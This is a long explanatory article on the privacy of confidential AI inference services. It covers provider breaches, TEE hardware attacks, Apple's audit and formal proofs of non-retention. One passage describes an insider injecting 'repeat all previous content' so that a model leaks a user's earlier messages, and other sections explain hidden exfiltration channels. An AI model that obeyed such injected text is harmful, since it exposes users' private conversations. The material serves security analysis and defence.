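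This proves only that somebody had stored the link, though KBY Technologies takes it as evidence that the full prompt was stored. Because the link came from the prompt, a service that kept it was still not processing the prompt statelessly.

On 24 November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax responded publicly to OpenRouter's findings. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including requests marked for zero retention, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Outsiders cannot confirm this without access to MiniMax's systems.

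Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It told users of three of these models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed.

### The providers that OpenRouter removed

OpenRouter is an aggregator, a company that accepts requests through one interface and passes them on to many AI providers. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers because of the findings. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter said that the tests had shown no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is now adapting Moore's method to run such tests continuously.

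OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Miller, relying on a post on X, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into, so removal alone does not prove that a provider was breached.

OpenRouter links to security notices from Phala and two other providers, Novita and Together. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July, months before most customers heard of any problem.

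Phala, one of the three providers on Miller's list, runs models only in TEEs. Miller calculates that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented on the list. But a sample of three is weak evidence about whether TEEs make a provider safer, and the details of Phala's breach are more informative.

### Phala: a server in bypass mode

Phala cites its published code and attestations as evidence that it keeps no prompts. Miller thinks proper use of the TEE should have stopped the theft that Moore's test exposed, but the server the attackers reached was running in a developer bypass mode. Programmers usually use such a mode to test software without the normal security checks.

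The attackers also had to get past Phala's outer defences. They did this through its monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Phala described the breach in a preliminary incident report and then a detailed one.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported in a public list of issues that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in development bypass mode. The attackers still found a server in bypass mode after his report.

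A user who checked attestations might have noticed, but only if their own app required valid evidence from the machine that read the prompt. Customers who came through OpenRouter usually could not make this check. Every company on such a route can read the whole prompt and answer, according to Dragos, and the customer's software connects only to the first. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent none after 11 November.

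### NEAR AI: an administrative function without a password

At NEAR AI, the attacker got into a server that was using its TEE. The server ran SGLang, an open-source program that runs AI models and accepts administrative commands at certain addresses, called routes. One route, which lets an administrator update the model, can run code contained in the data it receives, so it is only safe behind an administrator's password.

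NEAR AI's settings never included that password, so the only barrier was its own proxy, which decrypts each request and passes it to SGLang. A bug in the proxy let an outside request reach an administrative route. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used the bug to run their own code inside the TEE.

Users could not have detected the attack through attestation. The server had started with the approved software, so its measurement was correct, and the attacker's code arrived later as data.

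In NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, the company listed what the attacker had been able to reach:

- The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, in some cases with plan and balance details, from a system behind an old chat product.
- They got access to 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE, including the agents' chat history, settings and logs.
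- Logs exposed the access keys of two customers of NEAR AI's cloud service.
- On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

NEAR AI found no indication that the attacker had opened the chat product's stored conversations or uploaded files. The company fixed the flaw on all its model servers, replaced its passwords and keys, and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. It also said it would now examine the software inside and around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

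### What teemoon saw in August

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of every NEAR AI server image since July, several dozen in all. These reviews have been more regular than WhatsApp's audits of Meta's servers.

In its August reviews, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. It did not notice that one of the routes could run code, or that a flaw in the proxy let requests through. After the attack, teemoon admitted on its incident page that its audits had "recorded the open door" and missed both of these problems.

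The August warning should have been enough for NEAR AI to add a password, which does not require proof that an attack is possible. The password would have blocked the attack despite the bug in the proxy. But NEAR AI had no obligation to answer a volunteer's review, and it is unclear whether anyone there had read it. Meta, by contrast, had to say what it would do about each problem that Trail of Bits reported, and the auditors then checked the repairs. A professional audit could have missed the same two steps and still led NEAR AI to add a password.

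### Venice: the key outside the envelope

Venice's encrypted mode uses a format that NEAR AI designed. The user's app encrypts each question so that only the protected machine can read it, and sends the user's public key so that the machine can encrypt its answer. The key travels in a header outside the encrypted question, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request.

An insider at Venice, or someone who had broken into its server, could replace the user's key with their own. The protected machine would still run its approved code, but it would encrypt the answer for the attacker. The question would stay encrypted, but answers often reveal the question, especially if the user asked for a summary of a private document.

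The researcher KTibow reported this weakness in November 2026. KTibow also wrote on X that Venice or Phala could insert the instruction "repeat all previous content" into a conversation. The model would then repeat the user's earlier messages in an answer that an insider could read.

Putting the key inside the encrypted part of the request would stop Venice's server from changing it unnoticed. It is unclear whether Venice has done this. Venice's public documentation describes the rewriting.

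### How four reviews missed it

Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March. Miller wrote one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, founder of the Paralelná Polis hackerspace, wrote two.

Reviewers' usual method may partly explain the failure. A reviewer collects the attestation evidence and looks for anything the operator could change without changing the measurement. This works well for flaws like the unmeasured settings at WhatsApp. At Venice, however, the weakness was in a label that another company's server attached on the way, and it could exist even if the protected machine was running exactly the right software.

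Having more people read public code is most likely to reveal more flaws if they look for different things. Four people who follow the same checklist are likely to miss the same flaw, and each favourable review gives the next reader less reason to check the code from the beginning. KTibow had a different background, having written a series of posts that trace which companies run the models that AI services resell.

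Professional auditors also misread code. In WhatsApp's case, NCC Group examined the same settings file as Trail of Bits but missed its most dangerous use. Still, a paid firm has to review everything on its list, including the dull parts that volunteers can skip.

Public code also helps attackers. NEAR AI's published settings showed that SGLang had no administrator password, and Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks on AI providers. Nothing published so far shows that NEAR AI's attacker found the way in by reading those files. But a company that publishes its settings and pays nobody to check them relies on well-meaning readers to find its mistakes before attackers do.

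### What outsiders could work out afterwards

Public code did little to prevent the attack on NEAR AI, but it let outsiders investigate independently. NEAR AI attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang and mentions neither the missing password nor the bug in its own proxy. Miller could point to the exact lines of the published settings where the password should have been. Without those files, customers would probably have blamed only SGLang.

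The records also help establish when the danger began. Because teemoon reviewed each server image separately, anyone can look up which releases had unprotected routes, at least as far back as August. Customers of a closed service would have to ask the company how long it had been exposed.

NEAR AI has kept its code and settings public, so outsiders can check whether it has added a password and repaired the proxy. They can check less at Phala because the monitoring dashboard was outside the TEE and attestation does not cover it. They depend on Phala's account of how the attackers got in.

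A fix in the published code protects users only once the servers run it. In November sol pbc released a new server image to fix two security flaws, one in the operating system's kernel and one in how the model server loads media. jer and extro disclosed that the old image, which has both flaws, would stay in service while customers updated their apps. Even a customer with the latest version might reach a server running the old image.

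## Apple's hardware: what an accounting firm checks that code cannot show

Source code shows what a program does, and attestation shows which program a server runs. But a chip signs the attestation report, and source code cannot show that the chip is genuine or that nobody has tampered with the server around it. NCC Group argued that Google's users must trust whoever makes the chip. They must also trust everyone who handles the server on its way from the factory and everyone who can reach it in the data centre.

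Apple hires the accounting firm EY to examine how Apple checks the hardware for Private Cloud Compute. Recent research on physical attacks shows why the hardware needs checking.

### A few minutes at the server

Since 2025, researchers have published several cheap ways to defeat TEEs. In each attack below, someone inserts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. The table uses figures from SecurityWeek, Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and the DDRop researchers.

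| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | $50 | Limited physical access | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | About three minutes at the machine, and control of its operating system | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory; Nvidia GPUs indirectly |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory |

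*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can overwrite the recorded fingerprint of a program on an Intel TDX server, which undermines the check that a phone makes before it sends a prompt. In the example at the beginning, the phone refused to send the messages because the processor reported 185f8db3, the fingerprint of an altered program. With this attack, the altered program could report the approved value, 2cf24dba, with a valid signature from the processor.

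Intel's optional, stronger memory protection would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' protected machines, but not from forging the fingerprint of a machine the attacker had started, which is all a dishonest operator would need to do. The researchers could interfere with protected machines on AMD servers, but they report forged evidence only for Intel.

Technicians and contractors with access to the racks could install the device, as could someone who intercepts a server in transit. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that law enforcement could compel a company to grant access.

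A valid attestation report doesn't show where the server is, either. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a genuine one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways to tie the signed evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's system for WhatsApp was among those affected.

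### Why the chip makers have not fixed this

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks were outside their products' threat model. Intel (2025) kept to that position after TEE.fail and urged customers to protect their machines physically. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations.

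That advice is awkward for a technology that is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, because the provider controls the building and customers who rent servers cannot physically secure them.

Software and firmware updates cannot fix Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), chip makers would have to change the processor's encryption circuits to address the weakness Battering RAM shares with TEE.fail. Intel's older SGX design for ordinary PCs resisted such attacks by encrypting the same data differently at every write. Server chips have far more memory to protect. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that, to cover all that memory, their designers left out the guarantee that it holds the latest data.

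For now, much of the protection has to come from guards, cameras and careful records. The researchers demonstrated their attacks on Intel and AMD processors, not on the Apple chips that ran all of Private Cloud Compute until June 2026. Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple wrote in 2024 that its design had to allow for a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server.

### How an Apple server gets its certificate

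At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An outside observer, whom Apple did not name in 2024, monitors the process. If the server passes these checks, Apple issues a certificate for keys tied to a secret in that server's chip. Phones do not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

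A fraudulent certificate could do as much damage as malicious software. If someone at Apple created a signing key on an ordinary laptop and obtained a certificate for it, the laptop could pose as a server running an approved release, and phones would encrypt prompts for it. A researcher who examined every published binary would find nothing wrong, because the server software would not have changed.

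Apple's defence is a formal procedure called a certificate signing ceremony, which can cover thousands of servers at once. EY's report for 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 includes Apple's description of it:

1. Members of three separate Apple teams form the quorum, the minimum group that must take part before anyone can issue a certificate.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, a program that automates most of the ceremony.
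3. The toolkit puts every server through five checks. A server that fails any of them gets no certificate.
4. For the servers that pass, Apple generates requests, and a certificate authority that it keeps offline signs them.

Apple requires the process to maintain a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life. The process must also confirm that each server contains authentic, untampered Apple silicon and that its configuration meets Apple's published policies. During the ceremony, the toolkit retrieves each server's software measurements and compares them with the transparency log.

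Other controls confirm that the devices holding the signing keys have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. If these controls work, they would expose the laptop's certificate unless somebody had secretly included the laptop among the servers in a ceremony. In that case, the laptop would have to pass the five checks.

An auditor can repeat the toolkit's checks by hand, because the toolkit can run one check on one server and list the web addresses it consulted. This is better than the screen share at Google, where NCC Group had to trust Google's tools. But the auditor still relies on the records at those addresses, and if a record is false, repeating the check by hand will give the same false result.

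### EY's opinion

On 25 June 2026, EY concluded that Apple's controls "were effective throughout the period" and provided reasonable assurance, though not certainty, that Apple had met its commitments and requirements.

Apple commissions a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months, so consecutive reports overlap by nine months. EY signed the latest report eight weeks after its period ended, but took more than six months to sign the one for the year to July 2025.

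The evidence behind EY's opinion is hard for outsiders to judge. EY says that it tested the controls, but it does not say how many ceremonies its staff observed or how many servers they checked.

The quorum makes it harder for one dishonest employee to obtain a certificate, but all three teams work for Apple. If Apple's management told them to certify a fake server, they might all comply. Google's internal procedures had the same weakness. EY's visits make such an order riskier, because Apple's staff would have to hide the extra certificate from an auditor who can repeat the checks. But Apple pays EY, and the published report does not show how hard EY looked for deception.

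### What the opinion leaves out

Apple defined the system that EY examined, including its boundaries, and chose which of the accounting profession's five categories to cover. It included security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not availability or privacy, although confidentiality partly overlaps with privacy. Apple had less freedom than Facebook did with PwC, because the American accountants' professional body, not Apple's managers, sets the criteria within each category.

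The most important gap is in the data centres. Apple owns some of them but also rents space from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which provide physical security there. EY did not evaluate their controls. It assumed, as Apple did, that the three companies:

- approve everyone who enters, and review the list of people with access every quarter
- cancel a person's access within 24 hours of the end of their employment record
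- control the entrances to server areas electronically and film them, keeping the images for 90 days

Apple collects and reviews these companies' own assurance reports every year. A user therefore relies on Apple's reading of an accountant's opinion about another company's physical access controls. The physical attacks described above take only minutes, so these controls would have to stop a technician carrying a circuit board. If someone discovered a tampered server four months later, the company might already have deleted the footage of the person responsible.

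EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider programme for managing cybersecurity risks. The examination also does not cover users' devices or requests sent to ChatGPT.

EY's opinion that Apple met its commitments concerns the controls over provisioning, the process of preparing and admitting servers. Apple writes that the report's main purpose is to describe the controls on the hardware, operating system and firmware of those servers. Apple's commitments also include a promise that servers keep decrypted data only as long as they need it to complete a request, but the opinion does not confirm that the servers delete prompts. The server binaries are better evidence about deletion.

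EY also warns that controls may fail because of flaws in a component's design, a breakdown at a supplier, or persistent attackers with advanced technical means. Accountants routinely include such warnings, but these three cover most of the ways someone might defeat a TEE's hardware.

### Most readers may not rely on the report

Anyone can download the report from Apple's website, but EY restricts its use to Apple's management, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and Apple for Enterprise customers.

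Other people whom Apple allows to read the report must first accept a notice. Under its terms, they "may not rely on" the report, gain no rights against EY and read it at their own risk. They must also release EY from any claims and compensate it for losses if they breach the terms. They may not refer to EY in connection with the report in a public document unless the law compels them to.

These terms limit EY's legal liability. They don't make its opinion less likely to be correct, and EY would still damage its reputation if it missed something obvious. But an ordinary iPhone owner who trusted a careless audit would have little chance of holding EY responsible. The ban on public references, if people obeyed it, would also discourage outside criticism like Megan Gray's of PwC's reports on Facebook.

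### No report yet for the machines at Google

None of the four reports on Apple's list, dated 20 July 2026, covers the Private Cloud Compute machines in Google's data centres. The latest period they cover ended on 30 April, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud in June. In the latest report, Apple describes the trusted hardware as its own chip and does not mention Intel, Nvidia or Google.

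On Apple's quarterly schedule, the next two reports would cover the years ending 31 July and 31 October 2026. It is unclear whether Apple has published them. Even if it has, it may not have asked EY to include the Google machines.

Google Cloud issues SOC 3 reports every quarter. Apple could read them to help assess Google's data centres, as it does with Equinix's reports. But an auditor's opinion on Google's controls would not show that Apple had checked each machine before admitting it to Private Cloud Compute.

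The missing audit matters more here than it would on Apple's own servers, because the Google machines use Intel TDX, which DDRop can defeat. Apple's design makes the attack harder because DDRop requires control of the host software underneath the protected machine, and Apple must also approve that software. An attacker would need to get around this requirement and have a few minutes of physical access to the rack. Apple announced the design three months before the researchers published DDRop, and it is unclear whether Apple has changed it since.

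### What could partly replace the accountant

EY's work would still be needed if Apple published all of its code, because a researcher couldn't tell from the code whether a certificate belonged to a sealed server or to a laptop. Technical measures can cover some of the same risks.

Suppose a public ledger lists 1,000 servers, and someone obtains a certificate for a laptop. A phone that checks the ledger will refuse the laptop if it isn't listed. If someone adds it, the ledger will have 1,001 entries, but an auditor who counts the machines will find only 1,000. Outsiders could see the number of entries grow but could not tell which one was false. In announcing its ledger for the Google machines, Apple did not specify whether phones check it or whether outsiders can read it.

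Relying on a single root of trust, the component whose signature the rest of the evidence depends on, is risky. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. Someone with that secret could claim that an outdated processor had the latest firmware, which would defeat the version check that WhatsApp added after its audits. Apple's two-vendor rule for the Google machines is meant to ensure that one stolen secret is not enough to fake this evidence.

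| Threat | Ledger that phones check | Evidence from a second vendor | Thorough audit on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key stolen from a genuine chip outside the service | Phones refuse it | Attacker needs a second key | No help |
| Operator certifies a fake server | Leaves an extra entry | Operator needs the vendor's help | Auditor could find that the server doesn't exist |
| Someone fits a device to a listed server | No help | Helps only if the second vendor's evidence exposes the attack | Access controls may prevent it, and an inspection may find it |
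| The chip's design leaks data | No help | No help | No help |

A second signature adds little if it depends on the first. The TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker could then run AI workloads without the protection that the evidence was supposed to prove. Apple describes its roots of trust as separate, but outsiders can't check how separate they are until Apple releases the technical details it has promised.

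Other proposals try to establish where a machine is and who looks after it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about technical assurance that a protected machine runs in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* suggests that organisations endorse particular machines, since hardware in a guarded building is harder to tamper with. Apple's certificates already work much like these endorsements. Somebody still has to check how the organisation chooses which machines to endorse and who can get near them afterwards.

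## Whether an attested server can still keep what it reads

Attestation identifies the program that will read the user's prompt, but that program may still save a copy. This is true even if the server's chip is genuine, nobody has tampered with the machine, and the user's phone has checked the attestation correctly.

In November 2026, Mohammad Husain and Viet Nguyen of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, demonstrated the problem on a small-scale model of Apple's system. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* describes two programs that passed the same checks and returned the same files, but one kept enough data to rebuild a small version of every photograph it handled.

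### What the phone's rule leaves out

Husain and Nguyen write the Apple device's rule, which requires a valid attestation and a logged measurement, as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

B is the server's program, m(B) is its measurement, and L is the log. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is in". A(B) is 1 if both parts are true, and the phone sends its data only in that case.

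The formula uses nothing about the program except its fingerprint. The claim that B keeps nothing is about the program's behaviour, and Husain and Nguyen write it as a separate statement, Φ(B). If the operator has logged two programs, one that deletes photographs and one that keeps them, the phone accepts both. It can detect that their fingerprints differ, but not which program deletes the photographs.

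Computer scientists have known about this limit since at least 2004. In a paper from that year, quoted by Husain and Nguyen, Haldar, Chandra and Franz pointed out that people want to know whether Outlook on a distant computer follows a certain security policy, rather than whether the computer runs Outlook 5.1. With attestation, people have to infer whether Outlook follows the policy from the program's name and the vendor's word.

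### Two programs and 27 photographs

Husain and Nguyen chose photographs because of Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple described in September 2026. It is meant to prove that a picture came from a real iPhone camera. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone uploads them to Private Cloud Compute, which checks the signatures and develops the picture into a JPEG. The server has to read the whole photograph to do this.

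Outsiders cannot install their own programs on Apple's live servers, so the two researchers wrote two small servers in Python. They used an ordinary signing key in place of the chip and a signed list in place of Apple's log. Both servers resized a photograph and sent it back. The second also used the photograph for one step of AI training in the background and saved part of the result to disk.

The researchers sent 27 public-domain photographs to each server. Both servers passed the attestation and log checks every time and returned byte-for-byte identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected that program, so the checks were working.

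Two small clues distinguished the second server. In the first version, it returned a different image fingerprint in a record that came with the photograph, but the client's rule ignored that record. The second server was also up to 2.1 milliseconds slower. A client that timed its requests very precisely might have noticed the delay, though a more careful programmer could postpone the training step until the server was idle.

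The experiment assumes that the operator has already approved a dishonest program, and it shows that the phone's rule cannot detect one. It is not evidence that Apple keeps or trains on anyone's photographs, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does. Their model left out some of Apple's defences. On a real Private Cloud Compute server, a file saved to disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, and Apple would have to publish the program, so a researcher could find the training step.

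### How a gradient gives away a photograph

The second server saved about 48 KB of a gradient rather than the photograph itself. A gradient is the list of numbers a training program uses to adjust a neural network. Each number measures how fast the network's error would change if one of its settings increased slightly.

A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a setting called a weight, adds up the results, and then adds another setting called the bias. Suppose a photograph has three pixels, with brightness values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the error falls by 4 for each unit that the neuron's total rises. Raising the bias by one unit raises the total by one, so the gradient for the bias is −4. Raising the weight on the second pixel by one unit raises the total by 0.9, so the gradient for that weight is −3.6.

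| Setting | Gradient | Gradient divided by −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first pixel | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight on the second pixel | −3.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight on the third pixel | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Bias | −4.0 | |

The last column is the photograph. Anyone who has the gradient can do this division, and it takes no special computer.

The real network read each photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each reduced photograph therefore contained 12,288 numbers at four bytes each, or 48 KB. Husain and Nguyen recovered all 27 reduced photographs exactly, apart from tiny rounding differences.

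They knew that the input could be recovered from this kind of network, and they stress how narrow the conditions were. The server trained on one photograph at a time. Training on two at once would have mixed them in the gradient, and simple division could not have separated them. At 64 by 64 pixels, small printed text would be illegible, but a face might be recognizable. A 512-by-512 version would need about 3 MB.

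A company that saved such gradients could truthfully say that it deletes every photograph. A check for stateless processing therefore has to cover everything the server derives from a request, including summaries, gradients and changes to a model. Apple's privacy notice for Reference Image mentions some data that leaves the server. According to Husain and Nguyen, Private Cloud Compute sends sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple, and Apple may keep some records, such as photo IDs, after a user turns the feature off. The notice does not say that Apple keeps pixels.

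### Six conditions for a server that keeps nothing

The dishonest server had to put its 48 KB somewhere. If it cannot write to disk, it can send the data over the network. If the network is also blocked, it can hide the data in a log or leave it in memory for someone to collect later. The operator can also load a new setting or a different program that reopens one of these routes. Ruling out all of these possibilities requires six conditions.

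| Condition | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| The measurement covers all code and settings | Examine the start-up code, or change a setting in a copy of the server and see whether the measurement changes |
| No readable data survives a restart | Examine the program, then use attestation to confirm that it is running |
| The server can reach only a short list of destinations | The same, if the measurement covers the network rules; otherwise an auditor has to inspect the live network |
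| Logs contain no user data | Examine the log filter and use attestation; an auditor can also search real logs for planted phrases |
| The server clears its memory after each request, or restarts often | Examine the program and use attestation, if the program does this itself; an auditor has to check it if staff do |
| No server runs an unlogged version | Phones check attestation against a public log; neither reading the code nor an audit can replace this |

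Volunteers can examine the program if the company publishes the code or the binary; otherwise a hired auditor has to do it. Attestation alone doesn't show that the measurement is complete, since a chip will also sign an incomplete one. WhatsApp's servers had this problem because their measurement did not fully cover their settings.

Code that arrives after the server starts is a harder case. NEAR AI's attacker sent code to a server whose measurement was correct, so anyone examining the program has to look for functions that run code they receive, as well as for unmeasured files.

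A log filter that allows only numbers, such as how many microseconds a request took, can still let private data out. A standard 64-bit number can hold any 19-digit figure, so a program could be written to report an account number from a user's group chat as a duration. To rule this out, a reviewer has to trace each logged number back to the line of code that calculates it.

Even a server that talks only to the user can leak data. A program could delay some answers slightly, and someone watching the network could read one bit from the timing of each answer. At that rate, leaking a ten-digit account number would take 34 answers, while leaking the 48 KB gradient would take 393,216. Closing the larger channels therefore protects photographs much better than short secrets.

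Whether attestation can confirm that memory is cleared depends on whether staff or the program clears it. An attestation report doesn't confirm that engineers restart the machines every night, because it identifies only the software. But if the program shuts itself down after 1,000 requests, anyone who reads its code can see that rule, and attestation shows that this code is running. Readers also have to check that the program clears the model server's cache.

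Other common safeguards keep intruders and staff out of the server, but they don't limit what the approved program can save. For example, The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists isolated virtual machines, encrypted memory and a ban on remote shells for Google's AI chips.

Husain and Nguyen recommend much the same approach for Apple's photo service. They want Apple to ban the program from computing or keeping anything it doesn't need for the picture, and to switch off lasting storage and outgoing connections unless an independent auditor has checked the exception. They also want Apple to document exactly what enters, leaves and stays on the server. These requests are sensible, and outsiders can already start on some of the work using the binaries Apple publishes.

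### When the service is meant to remember

Google built Private AI Compute to erase all context when a task ends. In September 2026 it announced plans to give the service a lasting memory, so that an assistant could continue a conversation on another device or days later. In the design Pogorelec describes, each user gets an encrypted database on Google's servers, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When a request requires the stored information, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected machine. The machine decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves any new context and encrypts everything again.

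With a service like this, Google stores the data and promises that only the user can unlock it. It can no longer promise to keep nothing. The new promise could still be a strong protection, because Google would be unable to read the text it stores, but verifying it requires different checks.

Researchers can begin by examining how the user's phone creates the key, where it stores the key and what it sends, much as Dittmar and colleagues examined Apple's software on a Mac. Since Google wants the memory to work across several devices, researchers also have to check how a key moves between them.

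The greater risk is in the protected machine, which must be able to decrypt the database while it works, so a malicious program there could copy the key or the contents. In a stateless service, each request gives such a program access only to that request's contents. If the service instead stores the gist of each request and a user makes 20 a day, a single request could expose the gist of 7,300 requests after a year. A stolen key would also decrypt any old saved copies of the database.

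For this reason, the phone should check the machine's attestation itself before it unlocks anything. In the launch design, Google did this check for the phone. If it kept that arrangement, users would have to trust Google's claim about which program was running, with their whole history at risk if the claim was wrong. Pogorelec reports that devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. Google would be wise to finish that feature before it turns on the memory.

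Deletion also gets harder to check. Suppose a user deletes a remembered diagnosis on Tuesday. Google's storage system could still hold Monday's copy of the database and send it to the protected machine on Wednesday, where it would decrypt correctly because it is genuine. The user's device has to store the latest version number to catch this. Changing the key and destroying the old one would make Monday's copy useless, provided that no server had kept the old key.

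A personal database also makes it harder for a service to keep its users anonymous. A request that needs a particular database has to identify it, and a label that stays the same for months would let Google link all of one person's requests, even without a name. Cryptographic methods can hide which record a program opens, though they slow it down, so a reviewer should check whether Google's design uses one.

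Google published an audit with the announcement, but someone still has to examine each new release of the program that decides what to remember.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Volunteers and hired auditors miss flaws when they read code, and testing misses them too. A function that accepts a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need almost 585 years to test them all. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once.

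To prove that a program always has some property, someone first states that property precisely in a specification. They also need a model of what each processor instruction does. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that AI suits this job because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI tries again, so its mistakes do no harm.

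Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Three projects in the autumn of 2026 showed how much that has changed.

Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they also account for any mistakes by the compiler. One property is forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if a key leaks later. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each one broke a security property.

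The proof covers less than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) says the researchers checked a small command-line program that links to the library, sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) says they left out the phone apps, group chats, key generation, use on several devices, and leaks through timing or power consumption.

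Anthropic and Theorem, a verified-software company, used Claude to prove that certain test programs cannot crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a total of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it fails. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory.

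*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about everything a complete Linux program does on an x86 processor, the family that Intel and AMD make. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It matters for data retention because an ordinary program saves or sends data through requests to the operating system, which a proof about one function deep inside a library would not cover.

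None of the three projects proved that a program does not retain its input. A program that copied every prompt to disk could still pass a proof that it never crashes.

Software checks the six million lines of proof that a commenter on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, asked about, so nobody has to read them. But people do have to read the specifications and the processor model, about 26,000 lines for Signal, because the checker can't review those for them. If a specification leaves something out, the proof is still valid and the gap remains. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification is now the main difficulty. Swiss Post's voting system also had a formal proof, but there was a flaw in something the proof assumed.

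Companies can also exaggerate what they have proved. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises a paper by Nadim Kobeissi, who uses the term "verification theatre" for projects that prove selected parts but describe their work as if they had proved more. The Ethereum Foundation has described previously unknown gaps in the formal verification of a system from the company Succinct. An AI provider could advertise "formally verified privacy" after verifying only its encryption library, not the program that reads the decrypted prompts.

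### What a proof of non-retention would have to state

A proof checker needs a more exact claim than "the server keeps nothing." Computer scientists use a property called noninterference, which compares two runs of the same program. The server starts both runs in the same state but receives two different prompts of the same length. After it has answered, everything that remains on the machine, and everything that anyone except the user has received, must be the same in both runs. If this is true for every such pair of prompts, nobody can learn from what is left which prompt the server read.

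The table applies the test to four things a server might remember. All three prompts have 14 characters.

| What the server remembers | "Dad has asthma" | "Dad has cancer" | "Dad has a boat" | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests so far | 501 | 501 | 501 | Yes |
| Length of the prompt | 14 | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| Topic | Health | Health | Leisure | No |
| Last letter | a | r | t | No |

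Storing the topic label passes the test for the first two prompts but fails once the third is included, so the proof has to cover every pair. Storing the length passes because the test compares only prompts of equal length, so whoever chose that test decided to let the length leak. Husain and Nguyen's dishonest server would fail because two different photographs would generally leave different gradients on its disk.

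A real service needs more exceptions. It may record how many words it wrote, for billing, or whether a safety classifier flagged the prompt. Both depend on the prompt, so the specification has to list them, which would let users see exactly what the provider may keep. Encrypted data also needs special treatment, because Google's stored memories would look different after every request. The proof would have to show that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the two runs apart. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved similar statements about Signal's encrypted messages.

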